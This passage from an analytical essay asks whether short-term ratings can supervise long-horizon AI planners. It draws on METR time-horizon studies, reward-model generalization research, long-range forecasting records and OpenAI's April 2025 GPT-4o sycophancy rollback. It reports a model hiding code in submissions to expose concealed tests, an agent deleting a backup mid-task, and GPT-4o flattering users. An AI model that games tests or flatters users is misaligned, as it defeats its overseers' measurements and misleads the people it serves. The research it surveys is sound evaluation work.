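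The trend in METR's time horizons is steadier than the individual estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons rose by 28–47% when the analysis took account of people's failed attempts, and a systematic error in the human times as large as the typical spread between people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. One untested possibility is that METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, which could bias the doubling time as well.

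Equal multiples of task length also add unequal amounts of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AIs without assuming that these amounts were equal. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, then climbed steadily. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Christiano's argument that the step from a month to two years is short on a logarithmic scale depends on each tenfold increase adding roughly the same difficulty, which isn't true within METR's range. Fithian's result doesn't show whether steps beyond that range would be harder or easier.

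Cheating can make a model's horizon hard to measure. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the horizon estimate depended heavily on how METR counted attempts to exploit the tests. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same agent software. In one task, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the contents of the concealed tests.

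In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's next update, which added much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by the news site The Information that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, with the length doubling roughly every 3.6 months. These figures are second-hand, though they fit the earlier trend.

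### The same agents in real work

Companies have begun to publish comparable figures for their own research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October, the company's agents went from completing 23% to 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% of tasks that would take four to eight hours. Agents that may finish half of METR's week-long tasks therefore complete only about half of OpenAI's two-to-four-hour tasks.

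Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the two kinds of data at 80% reliability. He estimates that agents reach that level on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure upwards for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Horizons projected from METR's benchmark were 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. Part of the gap arises because METR measures task length by timing people who are new to the project, and an expert who knows it may be up to ten times faster. Correcting for a tenfold difference would still leave a factor of three or four for the messiness of real work.

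The type of work mattered more than its length in OpenAI's tasks. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. A job's length alone would therefore give an engineer a poor idea of whether the planner could do it.

### Where long tasks break down

To find out why agents fail on longer tasks, researchers have to lengthen a task without changing much else. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, did this with tasks involving websites, computer operating systems, databases and simulated robots. They defined a task's intrinsic horizon as the fewest actions that would complete it. Finding and buying headphones under $200 might have an intrinsic horizon of eight, even if an agent takes more actions. They then lengthened tasks by adding necessary steps in the middle, such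 as permission checks, or by joining several tasks into one. They collected more than 3,100 runs by versions of GPT-5 and Claude.

Success rates fell as tasks got longer, but the length at which they fell varied widely. A simulated robot that could reliably move one block sometimes failed completely once a task took three steps, while agents working on websites handled a similar number of steps well. On longer tasks, bad planning and lost information became the main causes of failure. For example, an agent forgot a restriction it had received at the start, or deleted a database backup before it had finished copying the data.

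Simple compounding of errors would not produce this shift in causes. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of misreading the screen at each step and a 1% chance of choosing a bad plan. It will fail more often on longer tasks, but half of its first mistakes will be misreadings at any length. If planning mistakes take a growing share, something about long tasks is making them more likely. A developer therefore can't predict an agent's performance at 200 steps just by compounding its error rate at ten steps. This gives some support to Ngo's claim that longer tasks are different tasks, though over dozens of actions rather than months.

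The results also bear on Alfour's third step, in which the planner becomes able to plan years ahead. Skill at short tasks did not automatically bring skill at planning longer ones. Reinforcement learning has driven much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) notes that developers find it harder to apply where success is slow to confirm. Planners have therefore improved mostly where someone could have trained a supervisor on the same results, which gives limited support to Christiano's side of the argument.

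### Why hours of work don't measure years of foresight

METR describes a typical long task as debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones. The agent runs the program, sees what breaks and tries again. In a longer task, it has to keep track of more of these rounds and recover from more mistakes. A planner that defers an inspection gets no such feedback, because nothing it can observe that week would give it a reason to change the decision.

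A twelve-hour horizon therefore measures a planner's ability to persist under frequent correction much more than its ability to predict. A planner could double its horizon by keeping better notes without learning anything about corrosion, and even perfect predictions of corrosion might not keep it from losing track of a long programming job.

The scoring leaves out distant effects as well. METR scores the work when the agent stops, so a program that passes its tests today and corrupts a customer's records next year counts as a success. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin quotes METR's own list of ways its tasks differ from real ones. All of METR's tasks can be scored automatically, none involves other agents who might respond, and very few carry a severe penalty for a mistake. Maintaining a water network differs on each count. Residents and contractors react to what the utility does, and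 one bad decision to defer maintenance can outweigh years of good ones. METR has also found that agents do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole instead of running automatic tests.

Researchers could separate the two skills by keeping the task the same and varying how long its consequences take to appear. They might have an agent write a maintenance schedule, a one-hour task, for each of two simulated towns, one where neglected pipes burst within a week and one where they take eight years. If the agent wrote good schedules only for the first town, its one-hour horizon would not have reflected the difference.

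### Judges trained on easier cases

The studies of supervisors test whether what a judge learns on cases people can check carries over to cases they can't. In *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) trained reward models on one kind of instruction and tested them on another. They made 69 pairs of training and test sets. Each model had to pick which of two responses followed the instruction better, so guessing would be right half the time.

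At first the results looked good. A 30-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA model, trained on easy pattern puzzles, was right about 75% of the time on much harder ones. After training on Python programming, the model was 84% accurate on American history questions.

The researchers then wrote examples to find out what the models had learned. In one, the instruction asked for an animal that barks and told the model not to answer in capitals, even though it would receive $100 for using them. Reward models often failed on such examples, tending to prefer the response that read more like ordinary internet text, in which people want money. On most test sets the correct response also sounded more natural, so a model could do well on history by judging how the text sounded, without learning to check whether the response followed the instruction.

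A supervisor of maintenance plans could go wrong in the same way. If good pumping schedules come with clear explanations and bad schedules with muddled ones, a reward model can learn to approve whatever is clearly explained. It would judge pumping schedules very accurately, but that would be little evidence that it could judge ten-year plans from a planner whose explanations are always clear.

Clymer and colleagues wanted to distinguish a judge that lacks an ability from one that has it but doesn't apply it. Let *S* be the judge's accuracy on the hard cases after training on the easy ones, *T* its accuracy after training on the hard cases themselves, and *Z* the accuracy of an untrained model that simply picks the more predictable response. They report

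elicitation = *S* / *T*

differential elicitation = (*S* − *Z*) / *T*

With *S* = 75%, *T* = 90% and *Z* = 70%, the judge achieves 83% of what it could, but training on easy cases accounts for less than 6 of those 83 percentage points. A high score on hard cases may therefore owe almost nothing to that training, even when people credit it for the score.

The researchers made a benchmark from the 15 most difficult pairs. Methods that worked on a model's internal activity did better than ordinary training, but on 6 of the 15 pairs they were still close to or worse than guessing. Because the benchmark includes only the most difficult pairs, 6 in 15 doesn't estimate how often transfer fails in general. The results do show that a judge can go from reliable to useless without any change in how it was trained.

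### Weak teachers and easy lessons

In December 2023, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI tested a related idea in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They used a small model to label examples, trained a much larger model on those labels, mistakes included, and checked whether the larger model did better than its teacher. They measured success by how much of the gap it closed:

gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

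The ceiling is the larger model's accuracy when it trains on correct labels. If the teacher scores 60% and the ceiling is 90%, a student that scores 75% has recovered half the gap.

On standard language tasks, GPT-4 with a GPT-2-level teacher recovered nearly 80% of the gap when an added term in the training objective encouraged it to trust its own confident answers over the teacher's. But ordinary training recovered only about 10% when the task was to predict which chatbot replies people would prefer. A reward model does this second task, so the weakest result came in the setting closest to supervision.

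The result on language tasks suggests that an engineer's imperfect ratings of ten-year plans might still train a supervising AI to judge such plans better than she does, provided her mistakes are hard to copy. Burns and colleagues acknowledged that imitating human errors may be easier for a future model than imitating GPT-2's errors was for GPT-4, because the future model will have been trained on so much human writing. If a supervising AI learned what corrosion human engineers overlook, and rated plans as they would, it would be the human simulator again.

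Two studies from 2024 kept the labels correct and made only the training cases easier. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues found that models trained on easy questions often answered hard ones about as well as models trained on hard questions. The questions ranged from primary-school science to university level. In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues tested evaluators by training a reward model on the easier levels of a mathematics benchmark, then having it choose among 1,024 attempted solutions to problems from every level. When a 34-billion-parameter model generated the solutions, the chosen answers were right 52.5% of the time, although nobody had supplied solutions to the harder problems for training.

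This is the most encouraging evidence that a supervisor's judgement can carry over, because the reward model had to choose well among many candidates, as a supervisor must when a planner searches through many plans. However, the conditions were favourable, because a step in a hard proof obeys the same rules of algebra as a step in an easy one. But ten-year plans depend on facts, such as soil chemistry, that never affect a day's pumping.

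### Newer judges and longer transcripts

These experiments used models that are now several generations old, and a stronger judge may make fewer of the same mistakes. Recent evidence is mixed. Wang and colleagues had a language model read the long records of failed runs and say what had gone wrong. On 40 of these records, they compared its answers with those of human experts using Cohen's κ, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The model agreed with the human labels at 0.84, while two human annotators agreed with each other at 0.61.

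An AI judge can now classify the mistakes in a long transcript much as people would, but it was explaining failures that had already happened. A supervisor has to spot a mistake while the plan still looks sound, and agreement with people doesn't help with mistakes that people also miss.

METR's November update included a test closer to open-ended judgement, in which models scored philosophical arguments. According to Newsroom America, the models did worse than humans. They also designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff considered none of them useful. Although neither task involved a distant outcome, the results suggest that agents' rapid progress on long, checkable tasks has not brought equal progress in judging work that no program can check.

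Chen and colleagues' survey found that developers have responded to long tasks by judging each step as well as the result. They warn that if training and evaluation score steps using the same idea of progress, a mistake in that idea will raise both sets of scores. At the utility, if a reward model counted every completed inspection report as progress, an evaluator that counted the same reports would judge the model accurate.

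The Freeciv study described earlier comes closer to varying the distance between a judgement and its outcome. But its judge trained on replays that showed how the positions turned out, so we can't tell whether training on short replays would have been enough.

Researchers could use the same game to answer that question. They could train one judge on what happens within ten turns of a position and another on what happens within 200, then test both on the 200-turn results. Everything else that usually differs between short and long plans, such as subject and wording, would stay the same. But a game can't show how a judge handles something missing from the game's rules, which is what went wrong in Calgary.

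### Somebody already knew the answers

In all the experiments on judges, someone knew the right answers to the hard cases. Clymer and colleagues could report 75% accuracy on hard puzzles because the puzzles had known solutions. They acknowledge that developers can't directly measure a judge's accuracy in fields where nobody can check its judgments, and they compare their tests to a wind tunnel, where engineers learn about an aircraft before it flies. A wind tunnel is useful because engineers know which features of the air it reproduces, but nobody has comparable knowledge about which puzzles resemble a ten-year maintenance plan.

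Access to the answers can also make a method look better than it would be in use. Researchers can try several ways of training a judge and keep the one that scores best on the hard cases, which a town with no ten-year results can't do.

A hard question is fundamentally different from one whose answer is not yet settled. When GPT-4 does better than its weak teacher, it probably draws on knowledge it gained before the teacher labelled anything. Clymer and colleagues also think this kind of training mostly brings out ideas a model already has. Training on easy cases can then work because the answer to the hard case is, in some form, already in the network. But no network contains the amount of salt a town will spread in 2034. The experiments therefore support Christiano's narrower hope, that a supervising AI can learn to report what is already in the planner's network, far more than they support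 confidence in a ten-year forecast.

### A test on plans that have already run their course

None of these experiments trained an evaluator on plans whose consequences appear soon and tested it on plans whose consequences take years to appear. Researchers could run such a test without waiting ten years by using old plans. For example, they could collect 2,000 maintenance plans that utilities approved at least ten years ago. For each plan, they would gather the documents that existed on the day of approval and record the network's condition one year and ten years later. They would then train an evaluator on the one-year results of some plans and test how well it predicts the ten-year results of the rest.

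The accuracy of the model trained on one-year results would need to be compared with that of the same model without the training, and of the same model trained on ten-year results from a separate group of plans. If the three score 55% (untrained), 61% (one-year training) and 70% (ten-year training), then one-year training has produced 6 of the 15 points gained from ten-year training, or 40%. If the model trained on ten-year results also scores 55%, the documents may not contain enough information to predict the outcome, so a low score after one-year training wouldn't show that transfer had failed.

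The researchers would have to report accuracy separately for plans whose early and late results disagree. If the two agree in 80% of cases, an evaluator that predicts the first year perfectly and assumes nothing will change afterward scores 80% on the ten-year question, but zero on the 400 plans where they disagree, which are the ones that resemble the postponed inspection. Chance alone would move the measured accuracy on those 400 by up to about five points either way, and by more if many came from the same few utilities and failed for the same reason.

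Keeping the evaluator from knowing the outcomes is the hardest part. A current language model has probably read about the Bearspaw main, and changing the city's name won't hide a rupture that restricted water use for months. Researchers could use unpublished archives. They could also remove the engineering evidence from each file and ask the model to guess the result from what remains. If it guesses better than it could from the general failure rate and the type of plan alone, it has probably recognized the case. The people who assemble the files shouldn't know the outcomes either, because they would tend to include the documents that turned out to matter.

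Even if an archive is unpublished, a model may judge its plans with hindsight. The training data of a 2026 model may describe ways road salt can damage buried pipes that Calgary's engineers had not identified in 2015. The model would then judge a 2015 plan using eleven years of later information, while a supervisor of today's ten-year plans has no information from 2036. The fairest evaluator would be a model trained only on text from before each decision. Such models would be expensive to train and probably weaker, since they would have less training data, and their developers would have to filter out old web pages that had been updated later.

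Old plans also come from people who weren't trying to please this evaluator. Researchers can add some of the pressure to please it by dividing the plans into groups of 100, having the evaluator pick the plan it rates highest in each group, and checking how those plans turned out. Christiano guesses that there are 10,000 usable one-year plans. If there were as many usable ten-year plans, the evaluator could make 100 such choices. But a planner trained on the evaluator's ratings would search much harder for plans it rates highly, and no archive has outcomes for the new kinds of plan it might find.

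## How early judgements have fared once outcomes were known

Researchers in a few fields have compared early judgements with later results, usually over months and in one case over 25 years. The closest match to a supervisor rating a planner's proposals comes from research on language models. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), researchers carried out ideas that other researchers had rated beforehand.

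### Research ideas before and after someone tried them

In an earlier study, the team collected ideas for new ways of prompting language models, all meant to be feasible within three months. Some ideas came from human experts and the rest from a system built on the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Expert reviewers who didn't know which were which rated the AI's ideas higher.

For the follow-up, 43 researchers named topics they wanted to work on, and the team randomly assigned each of them an anonymous idea from those topics. Nineteen of the ideas came from people and 24 from the AI. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours each and wrote up their results in short papers. Fifty-eight reviewers, again blind to the source, then wrote 181 reviews of the finished projects.

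| Score (1–10) | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | Change | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | −0.01 | 5.78 | 4.73 | −1.05 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | +0.08 | 5.65 | 3.90 | −1.76 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | −0.05 | 6.00 | 4.13 | −1.88 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | −0.63 | 5.38 | 3.41 | −1.98 |

Before anyone ran the experiments, "effectiveness" meant how well reviewers expected a method to work, and afterwards it meant how well the method had worked. The AI ideas initially scored higher than the human ones on all four measures, but their scores fell significantly more on each and ended up lower.

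It is less certain that the AI ideas were worse than the human ones. When each of the 181 reviews is counted separately, the human ideas score significantly higher after execution on everything except novelty, but reviews of the same project are not independent. When each idea is counted once, none of the differences after execution is statistically significant. The study therefore shows fairly convincingly that reviewers had overrated the AI ideas relative to the human ones, but only suggests that the human ideas were better.

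### What could explain the fall

Researchers seem to have carried out the AI ideas about as well and as faithfully as the human ones. Reviewers' ratings of how faithful each project was to the original idea averaged 6.48 out of 10 for human ideas and 6.42 for AI ideas, and code quality averaged 3.58 out of 5 in both groups. Si and colleagues also checked every change these researchers had made, about three per idea in each group, and all of them concerned experimental details such as the choice of data set. They had excluded one further project because the idea was too vague to carry out without inventing the method. Researchers spent less time on the AI ideas, an average of 94 hours each compared with 113 for the human ones. The team attributes this difference to the small sample, but it may have put the AI ideas at a disadvantage.

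Some changes mattered to the reviewers. One AI idea proposed having native speakers of several languages rate a model's outputs, and an early reviewer thought this could be a major contribution. The researcher who carried it out replaced the native speakers with a language model to save time and money, and a later reviewer complained that nobody could tell whether the outputs had improved. Six AI ideas had a human evaluation replaced in this way, and no human idea did. When the team left those six out, the AI ideas' scores still fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores.

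The more important explanation seems to be that reviewers considered different things in the two rounds. Early reviewers often assumed the experiments would succeed and rated how good success would be. Nearly all later reviewers considered whether the method had worked. They also noticed weak comparisons, missing analyses and high computing costs, which early reviewers had mostly overlooked.

Judging proposals as if they will succeed favours ambitious ones. Suppose one idea is worth 8 points if it works and has a 20% chance of working, while another is worth 5 points and has an 80% chance, and failure is worth nothing. A reviewer who assumes success prefers the first idea, even though it is worth 1.6 points on average and the second is worth 4.

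### Approval that leans towards one source

The AI ideas led by 1.17 points on expected effectiveness but ended up 0.66 behind, a swing of 1.83. If the early scores had only been noisy, the errors would have largely cancelled out within each group, and more reviewers would have made the comparison more accurate. Here, more reviewers of the same kind would only have made everyone more confident in the AI's lead. In the Riverside employment programme described earlier, the forecasting error was equal for both groups, so it cancelled when the analysts subtracted one group's forecast from the other's. In this comparison the error was much larger for one group, so it determined which group came out ahead.

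A supervisor who knew about this could subtract 1.83 points from the score of every AI idea, but she would need to know which ideas came from the AI and how earlier ideas from the same source had turned out. Developers replace their models every few months, so a correction worked out for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, could be wrong for its successors.

The correction also wouldn't help her choose among the AI ideas. Expected and actual effectiveness had a correlation of 0.17 among the AI ideas and 0.02 among the human ideas. The AI ideas that had seemed most exciting tended to end up less exciting than the others (a correlation of −0.32), but with only 24 ideas, that could easily be chance. Each score averages only a few reviewers' opinions, and the noise in both rounds pulls correlations towards zero, so the early scores may be somewhat more informative than these figures suggest.

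The reviewers' scores favoured the AI's ideas even though nobody in the study had trained it on those scores. Training a planner on them would give it an incentive to learn what causes this preference.

### Follow-ups in 2026

*IdeaScientist* (2026) points out that a project's final score reflects the skill of whoever carried it out as well as the quality of the idea. Random assignment keeps this from systematically favouring either group, but it still adds noise to each idea's score. *The Ideation Bottleneck* (2026), which compares economics research by AI systems and by people, gives some sense of how much, with a correlation of only 0.098 between the quality of an idea and the quality of its execution. The AI systems' ideas were 2.23 standard deviations weaker than the economists', and their execution was 0.90 standard deviations weaker, so evaluators don't prefer AI ideas in every field.

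Li and Chen (2026), in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*, tested whether a judge can recognize an idea that has been through experiments. Each of their 26 pairs contained a version of an idea that researchers had carried out and an untested rewrite. A judge reading only the text rated the rewrite higher in ten pairs, and letting the judge look up literature did not prevent this. Even if the judge preferred the tested version in all 16 other pairs, a coin toss would do at least as well about one time in six. Some of the rewrites may also have been better ideas, since nobody carried them out to check.

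Proposals can be refined to score higher before anyone spends 100 hours on them. Zhang (2026), in *Budgeted Subset Refinement for Execution-Aware LLM Research Ideation*, had a small language model write ideas, refine them, and score them for details such as a named data set, a comparison method and likely points of failure. The average score rose from 3.9 for raw ideas to 6.4 when the model refined all of them. Blind scoring of a sample by other models also broadly showed an improvement. Nobody carried out any of the ideas, and Zhang says the scores are no substitute for doing so. Because the score rewards completeness, it would rise whether refining produced better experiments or only more complete proposals.

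### Forecasts up to 25 years ahead

Research on prompting gives results within months, so the best evidence on longer delays comes from world politics. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock scored experts' forecasts of events one to five years ahead. Specialists struggled to beat experts from other fields, and often did no better than someone who assumed that events would keep happening at their usual rate. Experts were less accurate the further ahead they forecast. The study had no results beyond five years, although people often cite it as proof that long-range forecasting is hopeless.

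The project had also asked a few people for much longer forecasts, in 1988 and 1997, and the last of the 25-year forecasts came due in 2022. *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) scored them. Forecasters had estimated the chance that various countries would declare themselves nuclear powers, or that their borders would change, within 5, 10 and 25 years.

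The main measure was the *Brier score*, (*f* − *x*)², where *f* is the probability the forecaster gave and *x* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. The base-rate rows in the table show the score from giving every country the event's average frequency over that period, which nobody could have known in advance.

| Forecasts | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
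|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear status, specialists | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Nuclear status, others | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Nuclear status, base rate | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Borders, specialists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders, others | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders, base rate | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

The nuclear specialists' error was still half that of the base rate at 25 years. Specialists did no better than anyone else on borders. Their error there was about a third lower than the base rate's at 5 and 10 years, but only about an eighth lower at 25.

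The accuracy of forecasts depended at least as much on their topic as on how far ahead they looked. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a further discussion of the data, reports how often forecasters gave a higher probability to an event that happened than to one that didn't. Nuclear specialists did so 97% of the time when forecasting 25 years ahead, compared with 86% for forecasts of border changes only five years ahead. A supervisor's reliability may therefore depend less on whether a plan runs for one year or ten than on whether she can already see the causes of its outcome.

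Accuracy fell more slowly on the topic where specialists had an advantage from the start, so an early lead over non-specialists might indicate which judgements will stay accurate over longer horizons. But this compares only two topics, using forecasts from 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Tetlock and colleagues chose slow-moving topics to give forecasters a fair chance, and they concede that the questions were easy and the period calm. On the other hand, forecasters spent only about a minute on each country, so they might have done better with more time.

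Most forecasters also raised their estimates too little as the period got longer. If the risk of an event is *f* in each period and the periods are independent, the risk over *T* periods is

1 − (1 − *f*)ᵀ

A 10% risk over five years therefore becomes 41% over 25, and people who started at 10% or more usually gave a lower figure than the formula implies. The engineer could make the same mistake with a water main. If the main has a 1% risk of bursting each year, its risk over ten years is nearly 10%, but she may be thinking of the 1% when she approves a ten-year deferral.

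The forecasts of nuclear war show that a good record can depend on a single event not happening. In 1997 the nuclear specialists put the chance of a nuclear weapon being used in combat within ten years at 5% on average, and the other forecasters put it at 13%. There was no nuclear attack, so the specialists scored better. If there had been one in that decade, the specialists' average error on the 10- and 25-year questions would have been 0.85, against 0.73 for the others. Similarly, someone who keeps approving deferred inspections builds up a good record as long as the main doesn't fail.

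### Why so few long forecasts have a score

Many old forecasts are too vague to score. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* quotes one from 1980 that the world's population would grow from 4.1 billion in 1975 to 6.35 billion in 2000. The true figure was about 6.1 billion, so the forecast was about 4% too high for total population and about 12.5% too high for growth. It gave no margin of error, so it is unclear whether to count it as correct. Open Philanthropy also notes that even a precise forecast can be impossible to check, because the data are secret or unreliable or because the agency that collected them has since stopped.

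Researchers also have little reason to start a study that will finish after they retire. Tetlock's team asked the 25-year questions only occasionally because few people expected forecasters to show any skill that far ahead. The same forecasters gave probabilities of nuclear war by 2047 and 2097, which can't be scored yet.

A newer project shows that the questions we can answer can be far from the important ones. In 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked 169 people about near-term and long-term threats to humanity. Some were subject specialists, and others were *superforecasters*, people with an outstanding record of short-range forecasts. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the specialists were more pessimistic, especially about the long-run threat from AI, and that four months of discussion barely changed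 either group's views.

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the two groups were about equally accurate on these. Their short-range records therefore give no reason to trust one group over the other on the distant risks, and a correct forecast of human extinction could never be confirmed.

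Judgements of plans are also harder to check than forecasts of events, because a town sees the results only of plans it approves and never learns whether the engineer was right to reject the others. Si and colleagues avoided this problem by assigning ideas at random, including ones with poor ratings, but a town could hardly do the same with ten-year maintenance plans.

### AI forecasters

AI systems might take over some of this judging, and they have improved quickly on short-range questions. *A Dynamic Benchmark of AI Forecasting Capabilities* (2024) introduced ForecastBench, which collects new questions every day from prediction markets, forecasting sites and published statistics. It scores AI systems and people as the outcomes become known. Because the questions are about future events, the answers can't already be in a model's training data.

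The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* put the best language model's Brier score at 0.102 in October 2025, down from 0.117 a year earlier but still 0.017 behind the superforecasters. It projected that models would catch up around November 2026. By July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found no statistically significant difference between several systems and the superforecasters. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, ranked slightly above the superforecasters on questions from prediction markets.

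Other comparisons are less favourable to AI. The AI system Mantic came fourth in a general tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus that ended in January 2026. But Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, which extrapolates from Metaculus data, puts the best AI systems at about 31 in July 2026 and the best professionals at 36, where higher is better.

The claim of parity has drawn several objections. The superforecasters last answered ForecastBench questions in 2024, so the institute has to estimate how they would do on today's, and it acknowledges that this estimate gets less reliable over time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* emphasizes this problem, though the company sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the matter. Good Judgment had also warned that early rankings can reverse. In March 2026 four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters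 on a preliminary table, but by April three had dropped below them as more questions resolved, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026).

On market questions, the systems are shown the current market price, and a system that copies it will do well without making any judgement. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) checked all 527 forecasters on ForecastBench in August and found that none had beaten the price it was shown, after correcting for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. Parity on these questions may therefore mean that both stay near the market price, which does not exist for a ten-year maintenance plan.

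The institute's July announcement gives no separate scores for questions that resolve in a week, a year or longer. Dominus lists Cassi's entry as "Cassi-2026-05-10", which suggests that it began forecasting in May. If so, by the end of July it could have results only for questions that resolved within three months. Older systems have longer records but are weaker. As long as developers keep replacing their best systems, no current system will have a ten-year record, or even a three-year one. Testing a new system on old questions would avoid the wait, but its training data may include the outcomes.

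### Forecasting events and judging proposals

The long-range results give the engineer some reason for hope. Corrosion is slow and has known causes, which makes it more like nuclear proliferation than border disputes. Tetlock and colleagues make a similar comparison with structural engineers, who can't say when a house will slide down a hill but can estimate how the slope, the soil and the foundations affect the risk. A supervisor who knows pipes might judge a ten-year deferral better than most people judge a two-year political question.

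But a planner trained on the engineer's approval decides which plans she sees and writes the case for each one. Her risk estimates could therefore be right on average and still be far too low for the plans she approves, as in the earlier example of picking the best-rated of 100 plans. By contrast, North Korea did not choose its nuclear policy to get a low probability from Tetlock's forecasters. ForecastBench's questions come from markets and statistics, and their answers also rarely depend on what the forecasters find convincing.

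The research ideas fall somewhere between political events and such plans, because they were written to be evaluated but the AI had not trained on the evaluations. Even without that training, reviewers favoured the source whose ideas later scored lower. The native speakers who impressed one reviewer never took part, and something similar could happen at the utility. A planner could justify postponing an inspection for ten years by promising a yearly survey of the pipe wall. The engineer might be right to approve that plan as written, but if she rates it immediately, the planner is rewarded for the promise whether or not the town ever pays for a survey.

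## What deployed systems have shown

Companies that run AI systems also approve new versions based on early ratings, then learn more once people use them. OpenAI has published detailed accounts of two approvals it had to reverse, one for a chatbot update that made the model flatter its users and the other for an internal model that worked unattended for long periods.

### Five days in April 2025

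In April 2025, GPT-4o was the default model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company updated the model. Developers tested many small training changes separately, combined them into one model, and evaluated that model for release. During reinforcement learning, several reward signals scored each response for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users liked it.

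The April update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Like other ratings given during a conversation, these reward whatever looks good at the time. OpenAI's early assessment was that the main reward signal had been keeping flattery in check, and that this and other changes may together have weakened it, though each had looked beneficial alone.

An invented example shows how that can happen. Suppose the main signal scores a candid reply 1 point above a flattering one, and three new signals each score the flattering reply 0.4 points higher. If the developers add any one of the new signals, the candid reply still scores 0.6 points higher overall, but if they add all three, the flattering reply scores 0.2 points higher.

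In its own review, the combined model generally did well on fixed sets of test questions, and the small number of users who tried it in OpenAI's A/B test seemed to like it. No release test measured flattery, although OpenAI's published rules for its models explicitly discourage it and staff had discussed the risk for some time. The A/B test also relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal that the developers had just added to the training. The test was therefore very close to a type one measurement, in Ngo's terms, when it should have been a type two.

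Staff who had spent time talking to the model were less sure. Some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged flattery. OpenAI chose to trust the good test results over their unease and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call". These testers had noticed something they could not measure, like the engineer who distrusts a plan for reasons she can't break into steps. But OpenAI does not say how often testers had felt the same about updates that turned out well, so it is hard to know how much weight such unease deserves.

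The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, staff could see that something was wrong. The model was flattering people, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. That night OpenAI changed the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. VentureBeat (2025) describes widespread reports that the model had even supported delusions and destructive ideas.

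### Was the feedback too early or about the wrong thing?

OpenAI gave two explanations within a few days. In the first post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. It planned to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. In the second post, on 2 May, it put more emphasis on the missing tests.

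The two explanations call for different remedies. Testers sensed a problem before the release and users complained within days, so a test that scored individual replies for flattery might have caught it immediately. OpenAI would have to wait months to evaluate an update only if flattery could not be detected before its later effects appeared. The case is therefore strong evidence that users' immediate approval can mislead developers, but weaker evidence that every early judgement will. Emotional dependence on a chatbot could take much longer to show. OpenAI was researching this too, but had not made that research part of its release process.

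Long-term satisfaction can also be misleading, because people may never learn that they chose badly. Someone whose chatbot praised a poor decision may still be satisfied a year later, like the shopper who never found out about the cheaper dishwasher.

The GPT-4o update also resembles the rating-seeking that Christiano feared. According to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, sycophantic models may work by "tailoring responses to exploit quirks in the human evaluators". However, the case does not show that GPT-4o was trying to influence its ratings. Rewarding agreeable answers can produce a habit of agreeing, which would be enough to explain what users saw.

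After the update, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process and rely more on staff who try out each model. It also committed to blocking a release over problems such as deception or unreliability, even if the only evidence was staff judgement and the A/B results looked good. For some releases, it planned an earlier trial with volunteer users.

### A model that kept trying

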